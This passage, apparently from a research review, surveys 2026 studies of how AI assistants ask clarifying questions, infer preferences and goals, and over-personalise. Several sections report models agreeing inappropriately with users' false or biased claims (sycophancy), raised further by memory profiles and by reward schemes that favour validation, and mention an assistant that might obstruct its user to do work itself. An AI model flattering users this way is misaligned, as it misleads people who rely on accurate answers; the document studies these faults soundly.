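The successors to all three models still seldom ask questions when their task is to find information. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as agents that operate a web browser. It used a language model to play 44 personas and rewrite 74 complete requests as each persona would phrase them, rather than removing a chosen piece of information. One persona, an older person, replaced the names of three businesses with a request for a gym nearby. The agent saw only the rewritten request and could ask the persona up to five times. On average, agents met 69% of the original requirements when given the original request and 44% when given a persona's version.

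On the information tasks, where the agent had to find and compare facts, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. None of the other seven models asked in more than 5%. On the action tasks, such as making a booking or sending an email, the same two models asked in 53.5% and 49.3% of cases. The agents were mostly following instructions. On action tasks, they asked in 78% of cases where the persona wanted to review the work first, and in 16% of cases where the persona told them to act. Asking more before an action still makes sense, because a wrong booking does more harm than a wrong search.

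Of the 609 questions that the nine models asked, only 24% concerned a requirement that the persona had left out. Another 53% concerned something the persona had already said, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. GPT-6 Astra asked the most questions, but only 15% of them concerned an omitted requirement. Some questions about stated requirements were probably confirmations that the persona had requested, so not all were needless. When agents on information tasks asked about an omitted requirement, they went on to meet it in only 10 of 33 cases.

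Better questions would have prevented only some of the failures. In 59.9% of the cases that scored lower than the original request, the agent worked on what the persona asked for but got part of it wrong. In 17.1%, it lost points only on requirements the persona never mentioned.

In another 11.2%, the agent had stopped because the persona asked it to. One cautious persona wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer. Two models left the offer as an unsent draft, and both scored zero because the original task was to send it. The simulated user rated one of them 5 out of 5 but gave the other a 2 because it still wanted the hire. A fixed marking scheme can therefore penalise the deference that the off-switch result supports.

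An assistant might ask better questions if it tracked why it was uncertain. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, propose that for each preference it predicts, an assistant should estimate how reliable the prediction is, whether it comes from this person's history or from other people's habits, and whether more data would make it more reliable. Suppose the manager's assistant estimates a 50% chance that she wants to keep the appendix. It might never have seen her decide, or it might have seen her keep the appendix in 20 of 40 reports. The basic calculation treats the two situations alike because the probability is the same.

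If the assistant has never seen her decide, it could usefully ask what she generally prefers. After forty reports, that question would be pointless because she has no general preference. She may still know exactly what she wants today, so the assistant should either ask about this report or do something she can easily reverse. The proposal also leads to more useful explanations, such as telling her that a suggestion comes mostly from other users' habits. An and colleagues have not tested any of this. Their examples concern a home assistant, which can observe the same small decision every day, whereas an assistant that helps with four board reports a year would take ten years to see forty.

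### When the first choice is impossible

One reason people change a request is that they can't have what they first wanted, which researchers can easily script. *ACCORD* (2026) includes this kind of fallback preference, along with three other kinds of preference, in 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios. In one scenario, a simulated shopper wants strawberry protein powder but would accept vanilla. It doesn't mention vanilla until the agent reports that strawberry is unavailable. The agent therefore has to learn the first preference, discover that it can't be met, tell the user, and find out what the user would accept instead.

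The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how fully the two strongest models satisfied each kind of preference in the scenarios they completed. An unsaid preference is one the user will state if asked. A flexible preference is one the user can give up for partial credit. A triggered preference forms only when the agent mentions a relevant fact.

| Scenarios and model | Unsaid | Flexible | First choice impossible | Triggered |
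|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Shopping, GPT-5.1 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Travel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Travel, GPT-5.1 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

In the travel scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.27 lower and GPT-5.1 scored 0.19 lower when the user's first choice was impossible than when the user had not mentioned a preference. In the shopping scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled impossible choices slightly better than unmentioned preferences, although the paper describes impossible choices as consistently harder. None of the five models tested satisfied every preference in more than 30% of the scenarios in either domain.

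The high scores for flexible preferences don't necessarily show that agents are good at learning a person's priorities. The travel scenarios award between 0.3 and 0.7 for a flexible preference that the agent fails to satisfy, so an agent that ignored all of them would still get about half marks. A better test would compare the preferences an agent gave up with the ones the user minded least.

This kind of change is also easier to handle than many real ones, because the simulated user has its second choice ready from the start and the agent always discovers the reason for the change before the user does. If the manager changes her mind after a conversation in the corridor, the assistant may see only a correction that contradicts an earlier one. It then has to work out whether she changed her mind or it misunderstood her the first time, which these scenarios don't test. The two explanations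 call for different changes to its notes.

### Preferences that do not exist yet

Asking can't uncover a triggered preference, because the person doesn't have it yet. In one *ACCORD* example, a traveller realises that she needs checked luggage only when the agent shows her a fare that includes it. Agents were much better at uncovering these preferences in travel than in shopping, probably because each booking had only about 14 options, while the shop had over a million products. Describing a few travel options could therefore cover much of what mattered. The shopping result is less certain, because the 100 scenarios contain only about 35 triggered preferences.

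In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) present CoPref, a user model centred on preferences the user has not yet formed. At each turn t, the user's *preference state* S_t is the set of features on which she has formed a preference. Earlier simulated users were in effect experts who could answer a question about any feature from the start. A CoPref user begins with only a few features in S_t, and the agent has to help her add more.

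What helps depends on the feature. CoPref borrows three types of feature from information economics, which classifies a product's features by what a buyer needs in order to judge them. The examples here are from the manager's report.

| Type of feature | What the person needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A question | How long the report should be |
| Experience | Examples to react to | Whether the summary should sound formal or plain |
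| Credence | An explanation | Whether to adjust the figures for inflation |

When the agent's message mentions a feature in a way that suits the feature's type, the feature enters S_t and stays there. Questions, examples and explanations all work for search features, but questions never work for experience or credence features.

Saracay and colleagues checked these ideas with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could answer a question or first request examples or an explanation. Every participant requested help with at least one feature. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Only gender was the same type of feature for everyone. The study supports the claim that people often need more than a question, but it counts any written preference as a success, and some participants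 may have typed something just to move on.

The researchers then built CoShop, a benchmark with 300 simulated users who shop for clothes, films or books. Each user has one target item in a catalogue of roughly 27,000 to 39,000 items. The agent talks with the user for up to five turns, searches the catalogue, and writes a report recommending five items. The user picks one, judging only by the features in its preference state. The agent and user succeed if the user picks the target, so the agent has to find the item and teach the user enough to recognise it.

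None of the five models tested scored above 56% in any of the three domains. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences in advance, but only 27.6% of the time after five turns with a CoPref user. Search ability was therefore not the main obstacle. Saracay and colleagues found that agents wrote reports that left out or misdescribed important features, so a user couldn't recognise the right item even when it was there. They also found that agents did too little during the conversation to add to what the user knew.

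The main reason seems to be that agents relied on questions. GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine per conversation. A garment in CoShop has about 37 relevant features on average, and the user starts with a preference on only four. About six of the 37 are search features, so even an agent that asked every useful question would leave most of the user's preferences unformed. For films and books, search features make up less than a tenth of relevant features.

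These proportions depend on how CoShop classifies features, and some of its classifications are odd. Martial arts in a film is among its most common experience features, but most people can say whether they want a martial arts film without seeing an example. A book's author is among its most common credence features, though nobody needs a technical explanation to name a favourite author. CoShop probably makes questions look less useful than they are. It also accepts only one exact item, so recommending a similar sweater counts as a failure even if the shopper would be equally happy with it.

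CoPref also simplifies the process it is meant to describe. Saracay and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences during a conversation, but in the model the target item fixes every preferred value in advance. The agent can only decide which of these values the user becomes aware of, whereas a real assistant might lead the user to want something else by choosing flattering examples. If the manager's assistant shows her one polished formal summary and one clumsy plain one, she will probably decide that she likes formal summaries. The benchmark can't detect this influence because its users' underlying preferences never change.

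### Whether more questions help

Results on this point disagree, partly because the researchers ran different experiments. Kaiyu Huang and colleagues, in their estimates, and Gulati and colleagues, in their timing tests, assumed that the agent gets the right information, and they mostly found large benefits when a goal was missing. Other researchers tried to make agents ask more and found little benefit or even harm.

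Li and colleagues reran GPT-6 Astra and required it to ask at least one question before acting. It asked 2.4 questions per task and took 9.5 more steps, but the share of requirements it met on the personas' requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%, a change small enough to be chance. On action tasks with the original, complete requests, success fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, with five tasks going from pass to fail and one from fail to pass.

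In those five tasks, the simulated user had answered with a constraint that wasn't in the task, such as a year for which the website had no data. In the main experiment, 78% of its answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted the task. A person also adds details when an assistant asks her a question, but they usually reflect what she wants. The experiment is therefore good evidence that forced questions don't help with this simulated user, but much weaker evidence that they wouldn't help with people.

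*ACCORD* tested a gentler method, which was to instruct the model to state before every step whether it was still uncertain about the user's preferences. In the travel scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall score barely changed, from 0.810 to 0.816. DeepSeek-V3.2's score fell from 0.802 to 0.440 because it often kept asking questions until it ran out of turns and never made the bookings. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may follow such an instruction better.

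The best results for asking questions come from training a model to estimate how useful each question would be. In an example from Jiatan Huang and colleagues, a travel agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about her but wouldn't help the agent choose, whereas asking when she has to arrive would. Their training method, CLEAT, therefore rewards a question only if it improves the outcome.

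CLEAT measures this by replaying the same conversation. From a given point h, the model continues several times after asking a particular question z, and several times without being made to ask it. The simulated user has the same hidden goal every time. The value of the question is

g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

where Q is the expected result after asking and V is the expected result when the model carries on by itself. V includes any questions the model would have asked anyway, so a question earns nothing for information the model would have obtained without it. A small additional program learns to predict g and tells the model to ask the most valuable question whenever the predicted value is above zero. This is the act-or-ask comparison again, with the values learned from trial runs instead of set by a designer.

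CLEAT, applied to the small model Qwen3-4B, had the highest average score in all ten test settings. On simulated travel planning, it reached 63.7%, compared with 26.7% before training and 50.5% for the best competing method. On IN3, its judgments of whether to ask were correct in 84.0% of cases, compared with 77.5% for the best competitor. Some of its other leads were too small to mean much, such as 24.9% against 24.2% on customer service for a telecoms company.

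A question that reveals more about the user isn't always more useful. When the researchers chose which questions to try in training by how much the answers would reveal, scores were lower in all six settings they compared, and in two of them lower than with no guidance at all. A question's value also changed as the model learned, and continuing to train the model without updating the predictions of that value lowered scores by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

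Even after this training, the model resolved every missing point in only 35% of the requests on a benchmark of requests with missing information. It may also ask too much in ordinary use, because with the threshold of zero, the user's time matters only on benchmarks that penalize using it. The method would also be hard to use with real people, because it repeats the same conversation to compare what happens with and without a question. A developer can restart a simulated user as often as necessary, but the manager can't have the same conversation ten times and forget it each time.

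## Controlled tests of over-personalisation and agreement

An assistant can learn something true about a person and give her a worse answer because of it. Suppose the manager's assistant has correctly noted that she runs marathons and that she wants to close the Leeds office. When she asks for a title for the chapter on staffing, it suggests "Going the Distance". When she asks whether the regional figures support closing the office, it tells her that they make a strong case, even though they are mixed.

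The first mistake is *over-personalisation*, using information about a user where it is irrelevant or makes the answer worse. The second is also *sycophancy*, agreeing with or mirroring the user at the expense of accuracy or balance. Sycophancy is probably more harmful. The manager can see that the title is silly and delete it, but she asked about the figures because she didn't know what they showed.

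More accurate notes would not prevent either mistake. Most memory tests can't detect these mistakes, because they give an assistant credit for using its stored notes and seldom include a case where it should ignore one.

### Notes that turn up in the wrong answer

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, wrote 1,700 questions to provoke this kind of mistake. The questions concern 20 users, whose histories come from LoCoMo, an existing collection of long conversations. A language model extracted a profile of each user, and another wrote questions aimed at three faults:

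- *Irrelevance* (418 questions). Most of these have nothing to do with the profile, as when a keen cook asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. In 100 of them the link is misleading, as when a software engineer asks how to entertain a six-year-old nephew.
- *Sycophancy* (400 questions). The user states a false fact, makes an extreme moral claim, or refers to a conversation that never took place, such as one about studying in Germany.
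- *Repetition* (882 questions). The user asks several related questions, and the test measures whether the answers all come out alike.

Six models answered the questions without memory and with each of five memory systems. The table gives some results for GPT-4o-mini, where 100 is the best score. RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) looks up similar passages from the past. MemU, like Mem0, searches extracted notes.

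| Memory | Unrelated question | Misleading link | Variety of answers | False fact | Moral claim | False memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 71.9 | 81.0 | 83.4 | 68.5 |
| RAG | 77.6 | 59.0 | 63.3 | 38.6 | 43.4 | 26.8 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 56.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 22.2 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 54.0 | 37.8 | 47.6 | 22.3 |

All five memory systems lowered every model's overall score, by between 26.2% and 61.1% according to Hu and colleagues. Several of these overall scores don't match the category scores they are meant to summarise, so the category scores are a safer guide. Hu and colleagues also conclude that more elaborate memory systems over-personalise more. That is true of irrelevance, where RAG did best with all six models, but with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2, RAG was worse than Mem0 at resisting false facts.

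The benchmark doesn't measure how often memory spoils an answer, because human reviewers kept a question only if the answer written with memory seemed inappropriate beside one written without it. They kept 1,700 of the 4,289 questions they reviewed. The prompt also included instructions to behave as the user's friend and, when relevant, to use memories to make the reply "personalized and engaging", which probably encouraged some of the faults.

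The researchers trace the problem partly to retrieval, because the memory systems returned notes even when none were relevant to the question. In Qwen3-8B, the retrieved notes received more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. (*Attention* here is the weighting that sets how much each part of the prompt contributes to the next word.) This fits the idea that the notes reduce the question's influence on the answer, although a high weight doesn't prove that a note caused the mistake.

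### Advice with a real history attached

The users in *OP-Bench* are constructed from written dialogues. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead uses real histories, collected from 38 students at US colleges. For two weeks, the students asked the study's chatbot, which ran on GPT 4.1 Mini, their everyday questions. Each student asked 90 questions on average, and a typical history was about 34,000 tokens long.

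To measure agreement, the researchers took ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all ten. In one, a traveller with a visa leaves a friend stranded in an airport for 17 hours and goes to a hotel. Five models gave advice on each story, first with no context and then with either a student's whole conversation or a memory profile placed before the story. A language model had written the profile from the same conversation, summarising the student's personality in at most 20 sentences.

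An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the writer had done something wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
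| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Two models depart from the general pattern. GPT 5.1 did not become significantly more agreeable with either kind of context, though it sided with the writer in 41% of cases to begin with. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable when given conversations but not when given profiles. Jain and colleagues suggest that Llama may write poor profiles, in which case the result doesn't show that it is less prone to agree with users. Llama also produced gibberish with 38% of the students' conversations, which the researchers excluded.

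The experiment can't show whether a short profile is more dangerous than the raw conversation behind it, because only the prompt with the profile also instructed the model to base its response on the user's personality traits. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction may matter more than the information.

Some of the increase did not depend on information about the students. When the researchers replaced the history with unrelated conversations of the same length from a public dataset, agreement still rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. How accurately a model could describe a student's personality made no significant difference to agreement.

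The starting percentages are less reliable than the changes. ChatGPT had shortened the stories and turned romantic partners into friends, so the forum's verdict on a story may not fit the new version. For example, one story now ends with someone asking whether it is wrong to want quiet time after work, and many sensible people would say no. The changes are harder to dismiss because the stories weren't about the students, and a student's personality should not affect whether a stranger behaved badly.

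The same students also helped test whether models mirror political views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained one policy the US government could adopt on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without the student's conversation as context. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics, from 1 to 4, without being told which was which. Adding the conversation made no significant difference to the ratings on average. Ratings were roughly a quarter to half a point higher when the model had described the student's politics very accurately than when it had declined to guess them.

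This suggests that a model has to work out someone's views before it can mirror them. However, the published regression doesn't test whether the students whose views the models guessed well also rated the explanations written without context higher. If those students' politics were already closer to the models' usual answers, mirroring wouldn't explain all of the association. A closer match also isn't always a fault, since a request for one policy has no correct answer.

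### Separating the profile from the conversation

A memory profile contains facts about a person, but it also adds text to the prompt and sets a personal tone. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, varied these separately in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used 3,298 messages written for 953 invented people. Each message contains a claim that is false, contested or impossible to verify, and annotations record whether it calls for correction. The study measures *inappropriate agreement*, so agreeing with someone who is right doesn't count against a model. The automatic grader matched the human majority on 92% of 299 answers.

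Fourteen models answered each message under 13 conditions. The prompt could begin with a one-paragraph profile, either of the person who sent the message or of somebody else. With or without a profile, it could also include a 32,000-token conversation that was personal, technical or a mixture. The table shows the average change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points, compared with the message alone.

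| Profile | Conversation after it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own | None | +6.97 |
| Somebody else's | None | Little change |
| None | Mathematics, science and coding | −1.45 |
| None | Personal, wholly or in part | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| The person's own | Mathematics, science and coding | +2.42 |
| The person's own | Personal, from the same person | +3.53 |

The person's own profile increased agreement the most. Somebody else's profile had almost no effect, so the presence of a profile alone doesn't explain the increase. The long technical conversation slightly reduced agreement, so length doesn't explain it either. Personal conversation increased agreement even when it came from a different person, so some of the pressure to agree seems to come from sociable conversation in general.

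A matching profile and a matching personal conversation together raised agreement by 3.53 points, less than the sum of their separate effects, which is about 8.7 points. The long conversation may have put the profile too far from the question, or already given the model much of the same information. If distance is the reason, a system that attaches fresh notes to every request keeps them close to the question, where they do the most harm.

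Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models when the matching profile came directly before the message, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The increase was no smaller when a mistake would matter more, at 6.99 points for high-stakes claims and 6.94 for medium-stakes ones.

Without any context, the models also agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages whose senders seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of messages whose senders invited it. After a matching personal conversation, these rates were 34.3% and 16.8%, so on average the history increased inappropriate agreement mainly with people who had invited disagreement.

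The researchers wrote each message to suit a particular invented person, so that person's profile was also more likely to be about the subject of the message. Somebody else's profile described a different person and was less likely to be on topic. It is therefore unclear whether a model was responding to who was asking or to a paragraph on the right topic that leaned the user's way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that invented people state their preferences more clearly than real ones do, which probably exaggerates the effect.

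The results are hard to reconcile on one point with the student study by Jain and colleagues, in which irrelevant conversation made three models more agreeable. Here it made models less agreeable on average. The student study used chatbot conversations about general facts and writing, whereas this one used answers to mathematics problems, and a model may pick up an accommodating manner more readily from the conversations.

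The much larger profile effects in the student study are easier to explain. Those profiles came with an instruction to respond to the user's personality, and the measure included every answer that found no fault with the writer.

### Rewards for agreeing

Personal context may bring out a habit of flattery that models have already learned in training. A common explanation is that they learn it because human raters prefer flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked three public collections of human comparisons. In each, they took the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers), 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (visitors to an open website) and 1.5 in Community Alignment (annotators in five countries).

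Those differences are modest and were often largest when the user was right. The exceptions depended on who was rating. When a user made a mistaken claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points.

Automated raters can introduce the same bias. Without mentioning agreement, the researchers asked a language model to write marking schemes for values such as supportiveness. The scheme for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated the user's views, and the one for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

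The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 20 pairs of marking schemes. In each pair, one scheme promoted a value and the other promoted its opposite. After training, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the schemes that promoted the values and 36.9% with those that promoted the opposites. The researchers had picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and 20 values chosen at random gave mixed results. So a developer who asks for a supportive assistant may get a slightly more agreeable one, depending on how the marking scheme defines support.

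### Adapting without agreeing

Jain and colleagues argue that an assistant can adapt to someone without agreeing with her. An adviser can take account of how a person sees herself and still offer criticism, and an assistant that recognises someone's politics can introduce other views. An example that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used to check their grader illustrates this. A tenant plans to use several fake accounts to ruin her landlord's ratings because he ignored black mould that made her daughter ill. The good answer accepts that her anger makes sense, rejects the fake accounts, and suggests one honest review with evidence.

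In the Bayesian calculation, the manager's wish to close the Leeds office is evidence about her goal, so it can reasonably affect which figures the assistant examines and how it breaks bad news. It is usually not evidence about what the figures show. But if she knows something the assistant doesn't, such as that the rent is about to double, her opinion should count for something, and the assistant could ask for her reasons.

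The model comparisons show that personal context need not produce more agreement. GPT 5.1 showed no significant increase in the student study, and Claude 4.6 Opus showed almost none in the factorial one. But neither study measured whether those models made good use of the profile in other ways. A model that ignored every profile would have done just as well. (None of the three studies covers newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.)

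Hu and colleagues tried to remove the harm and keep the benefit with a filter, Self-ReCheck, which uses a language model to judge whether each retrieved note would help answer the question and discards those that would not. With Qwen3-8B, it raised scores on *OP-Bench* by 29% on average and scores on LoCoMo's own questions by 3%. LoCoMo tests whether an assistant can recall facts from old conversations, so the 3% rise shows that the filter kept useful facts, but not that the answers suited the person.

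They also tested five existing methods with GPT-4o-mini. The table compares two of them, both applied to MemU. One uses worked examples to teach the model to discard irrelevant notes, and the other makes the model criticise and rewrite its first answer.

| Method | Unrelated question | False fact | Moral claim | False memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.9 | 81.0 | 83.4 | 68.5 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.8 | 47.6 | 22.3 |
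| MemU, notes filtered | 79.5 | 51.0 | 49.6 | 26.4 |
| MemU, answer rewritten | 41.7 | 56.0 | 55.0 | 26.5 |

Filtering reversed about two-thirds of the loss that memory caused on unrelated questions, but only about a twentieth of the loss on moral claims. Rewriting helped more with false facts and moral claims, but very little with irrelevance. Neither method came close to the results without memory on any kind of sycophancy. This may be partly because the prompt still included an instruction to give a personalised and engaging reply after the filter had removed every note.

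A more basic difficulty is that relevance is the wrong test for sycophancy. A relevance filter should discard the note about marathons when the manager wants a chapter title. But when she asks about the Leeds office, the filter would probably keep the note about it because it is relevant, even though that note is the most likely to bias the answer.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out when a task calls for factual correction. A narrower version would keep notes on how she likes to work separate from notes on what she believes, and withhold only the beliefs when she asks a factual question. She could then have the short summary she prefers and still learn that the figures are mixed. None of the three studies tested this, and it has a drawback. An assistant that can't see her opinion of the Leeds office can't tell that the mixed figures are what she will most need explained.

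## Experiments with human participants

Experiments with people can check whether an assistant trained on a model of human behaviour also helps humans, and whether what people accept or correct is a good guide to what they want. A manager may undo half of her assistant's edits to a report, or approve them all unread because she is late for a meeting, but a simulated user does these things only if a researcher has arranged it.

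### Building a house from someone else's plan

Laidlaw and colleagues used a simplified version of the building game Minecraft to test the assistance game, in which only the person knows the shared goal. A person and an assistant build a house in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding air or one of nine kinds of block. The person sees a transparent blueprint of the finished house, while the assistant sees only the blocks in place and what the person does. Both can move, and place or break blocks, but they can't talk, so the assistant can't ask questions. Their shared score rises by 1 when either brings the structure a step closer to the blueprint and falls by 1 when either takes it a step further away.

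The game has more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. An assistant can't list them all and update the probability of each, as it could with two goals such as brevity and completeness.

The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that shifts a program's behaviour towards whatever has earned more reward. It failed, probably because the reward was too noisy. Much of the shared score depended on what the person did, and even a sensible guess about a wall sometimes lost a point. The clearest pattern early in training was that placing and breaking blocks usually lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own actions helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might learn to obstruct the person so it could do the work itself.

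Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from deciding. A neural network reads the history of the game and predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. It also estimates which of the assistant's moves look promising and how many points the rest of the game will bring. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then tries out sequences of moves in simulation. After each move by the assistant, it draws a likely move by the person from the network's predictions and estimates the reward by averaging over the possible houses:

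expected reward = Σ_θ P(θ | history) × reward for both moves if the goal is θ

Suppose the network gives a 70% chance that a position should hold stone. The expected value of placing stone there is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1, or 0.4 points. If we ignore later moves, any probability above 50% justifies placing the block. Cutting the manager's appendix without asking required 90%, because a wrong cut lost nine times what a right one gained. Acting on a guess carries little risk in Minecraft because one action removes a misplaced block.

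The table shows results with a simulated builder that imitated people, on houses the assistant had not met in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Switching off the search after training made no difference, so its main benefit was in training the network.

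The choice of simulated builder also affected how helpful the assistant was. Laidlaw and colleagues made eight builders and compared them with recordings of five people. Two of the eight pursued the highest score, one of them in a way that approximates the Boltzmann choice model. These two predicted people's moves badly and completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, while people completed 25%. Assistants trained with them were also the least helpful when paired with the other builders. Builders that only copied the recordings were too slow, completing about 9%. The best builder combined copying with planning and completed 26%. These results support the earlier warning about misspecification and suggest that a few hours of human recordings can correct much of the problem in a narrow task.

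Sixteen people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate human helpers, and with an experienced Minecraft player who could not see the blueprint. The order varied, and participants did not know which helper they had. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the experienced player and 1.7 for the imitating assistant.

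AssistanceZero never waits for a request, so these ratings are also evidence about proactive assistance. The imitating assistant acted less, building only about 3% of the house in simulation. People seem to have preferred an assistant that acted and sometimes made mistakes to one that hardly acted, at least when they could easily undo the mistakes. They might feel differently about an assistant that sends emails, because a sent email is hard to take back.

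Participants particularly liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one game it had built the walls too tall. When the person broke a single block, the assistant worked out the right height and broke the other extra blocks. No programmer had written a rule for this. It probably worked because most houses have walls with level tops and players have little reason to break a correct block, so one break is strong evidence about the whole row. When the manager deletes one table, that is weaker evidence about the other tables, because reports are less regular than houses and she may delete a table that is correct.

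The study shows that an assistant can infer a detailed goal from a person's actions when that person knows the goal exactly. Participants did not have to decide what they wanted, because the blueprint specified it.

### What a week of screenshots reveals

In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) tried to infer people's long-term aims from their everyday computer use. Their program, Tempo, took screenshots on 14 people's laptops for a week. A language model described the screenshots, grouped the descriptions into actions and the actions into activities, and then proposed *strivings*, a psychologist's term for pursuits that a person keeps returning to. In one case, the model grouped watching classical music, ordering food and following election news into an activity about managing homesickness, and linked that to a striving to stay close to family and culture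 while living abroad.

Participants first answered twelve questions on topics such as their roles, routines, sources of stress and priorities. To find out what Tempo could infer on its own, the researchers also ran one version without these answers and another without the answers or the intermediate levels. Participants saw the results only after the week ended, and rated them on a scale from −3 to +3.

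Participants rated about 80% of the strivings positively for accuracy in each of the three versions, so screenshots alone were enough to produce statements that people recognised. But adding the answers made more difference to whether strivings reflected the person's priorities, raising the share rated positively from 73% to 87%. The intermediate levels improved the set of strivings as a whole. Between the two versions without the answers, the set's average rating for reflecting what mattered to the person, and not just what they happened to do, was 0.79 with the levels and 0.07 without them.

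These ratings may be too high. Several participants accepted strivings without checking the evidence because they found them validating, and people readily see themselves in vague descriptions of personality. The questionnaire also led Tempo to make some confident mistakes. One participant pointed out that they were not changing career to become a software engineer, and another thought Tempo had read too much of the questionnaire into mundane actions.

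In a lab session at the end of the week, participants could rewrite, remove or merge strivings and move activities between them. Sapkota had already made such a correction while using Tempo, which had filed messages about ethics approval and a paper's logistics under building a professional network, although they were administrative work. When Sapkota removed that activity, Tempo reassigned the messages to research and merged two strivings into one. Unlike a simple rejection, such an edit identifies which step of the system's reasoning went wrong.

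Of the 14 participants, 93% found the system's reasoning transparent enough when they could trace a striving down through its activities and actions, compared with 43% when they saw only a striving and its screenshots. The two screens showed strivings from different versions of the system, so tracing may not explain the whole difference. But participants' comments also suggest that it helped. With screenshots alone, they could often tell that a striving was wrong but not why.

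Participants who knew why a goal was mistaken could not always correct it. One said of a mistaken goal, "I don't really know what the goal is myself", and wanted several alternatives to choose from. This is the same problem of unformed preferences that appeared in simulation.

Sapkota and colleagues argue that the person must have the final say over how such a system represents them, for two reasons. The first is the identification problem: the same behavior can fit different goals. Someone who researches a new city may want a stable home for a growing family, or may want to leave a place where they no longer belong. The second is that the system will act for this person, so if it chooses an interpretation without them, it imposes that choice on them. Limiting the system to goals that people state themselves would avoid this, but the system could then no longer infer goals they have not yet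 put into words.

The first reason is weaker when the person doesn't know the answer either. The second still applies, because being unsure of your own goals doesn't give a program the right to decide them. But the record can be wrong even when the user has the final say over it. Tempo keeps a user's wording exactly as written until the user changes it, so an edit can go out of date just as a standing instruction can. Sapkota and colleagues suggest that future systems point out when new behaviour departs from an old edit. That seems a good compromise, because the user still decides whether to change the record.

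They also built a prototype that uses strivings to offer unrequested help. When Sapkota looked at a health-monitoring service for family members late one night, a simpler system suggested comparing products. The prototype suggested setting aside half an hour before the next assignment to finish evaluating the service and send Sapkota's parents an update. Whether this suggestion is more thoughtful or more intrusive than the simpler one depends on whether the inferred motive is right. Nobody has tested how other people would react to such suggestions.

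### Whether people notice an assistant's doubt

Someone can correct a misreading only if they realise it may have happened. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this with a puzzle in which one partner sees a target pattern of four blocks and the other chooses from 24 similar-looking pieces. "The pink spiral piece" may sound precise to the first partner and still fit two pieces. In the recorded games, a person gave the instructions and GPT-4.1 placed the pieces. The model often just repeated the person's description, which gave no hint of a mistake.

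The researchers showed one of five versions of these exchanges to each of 210 people, who took the role of the partner giving instructions. Participants judged whether the model had chosen the right piece and said what they would do next. The model had chosen correctly only about 36% of the time. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures using Bayes' rule.

| What participants saw | Accepted a right piece | Accepted a wrong piece | Chance that an accepted piece was right |
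|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 37% |
| With an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 44% |
| With a description, and doubt expressed only about wrong pieces | 74% | 36% | 54% |
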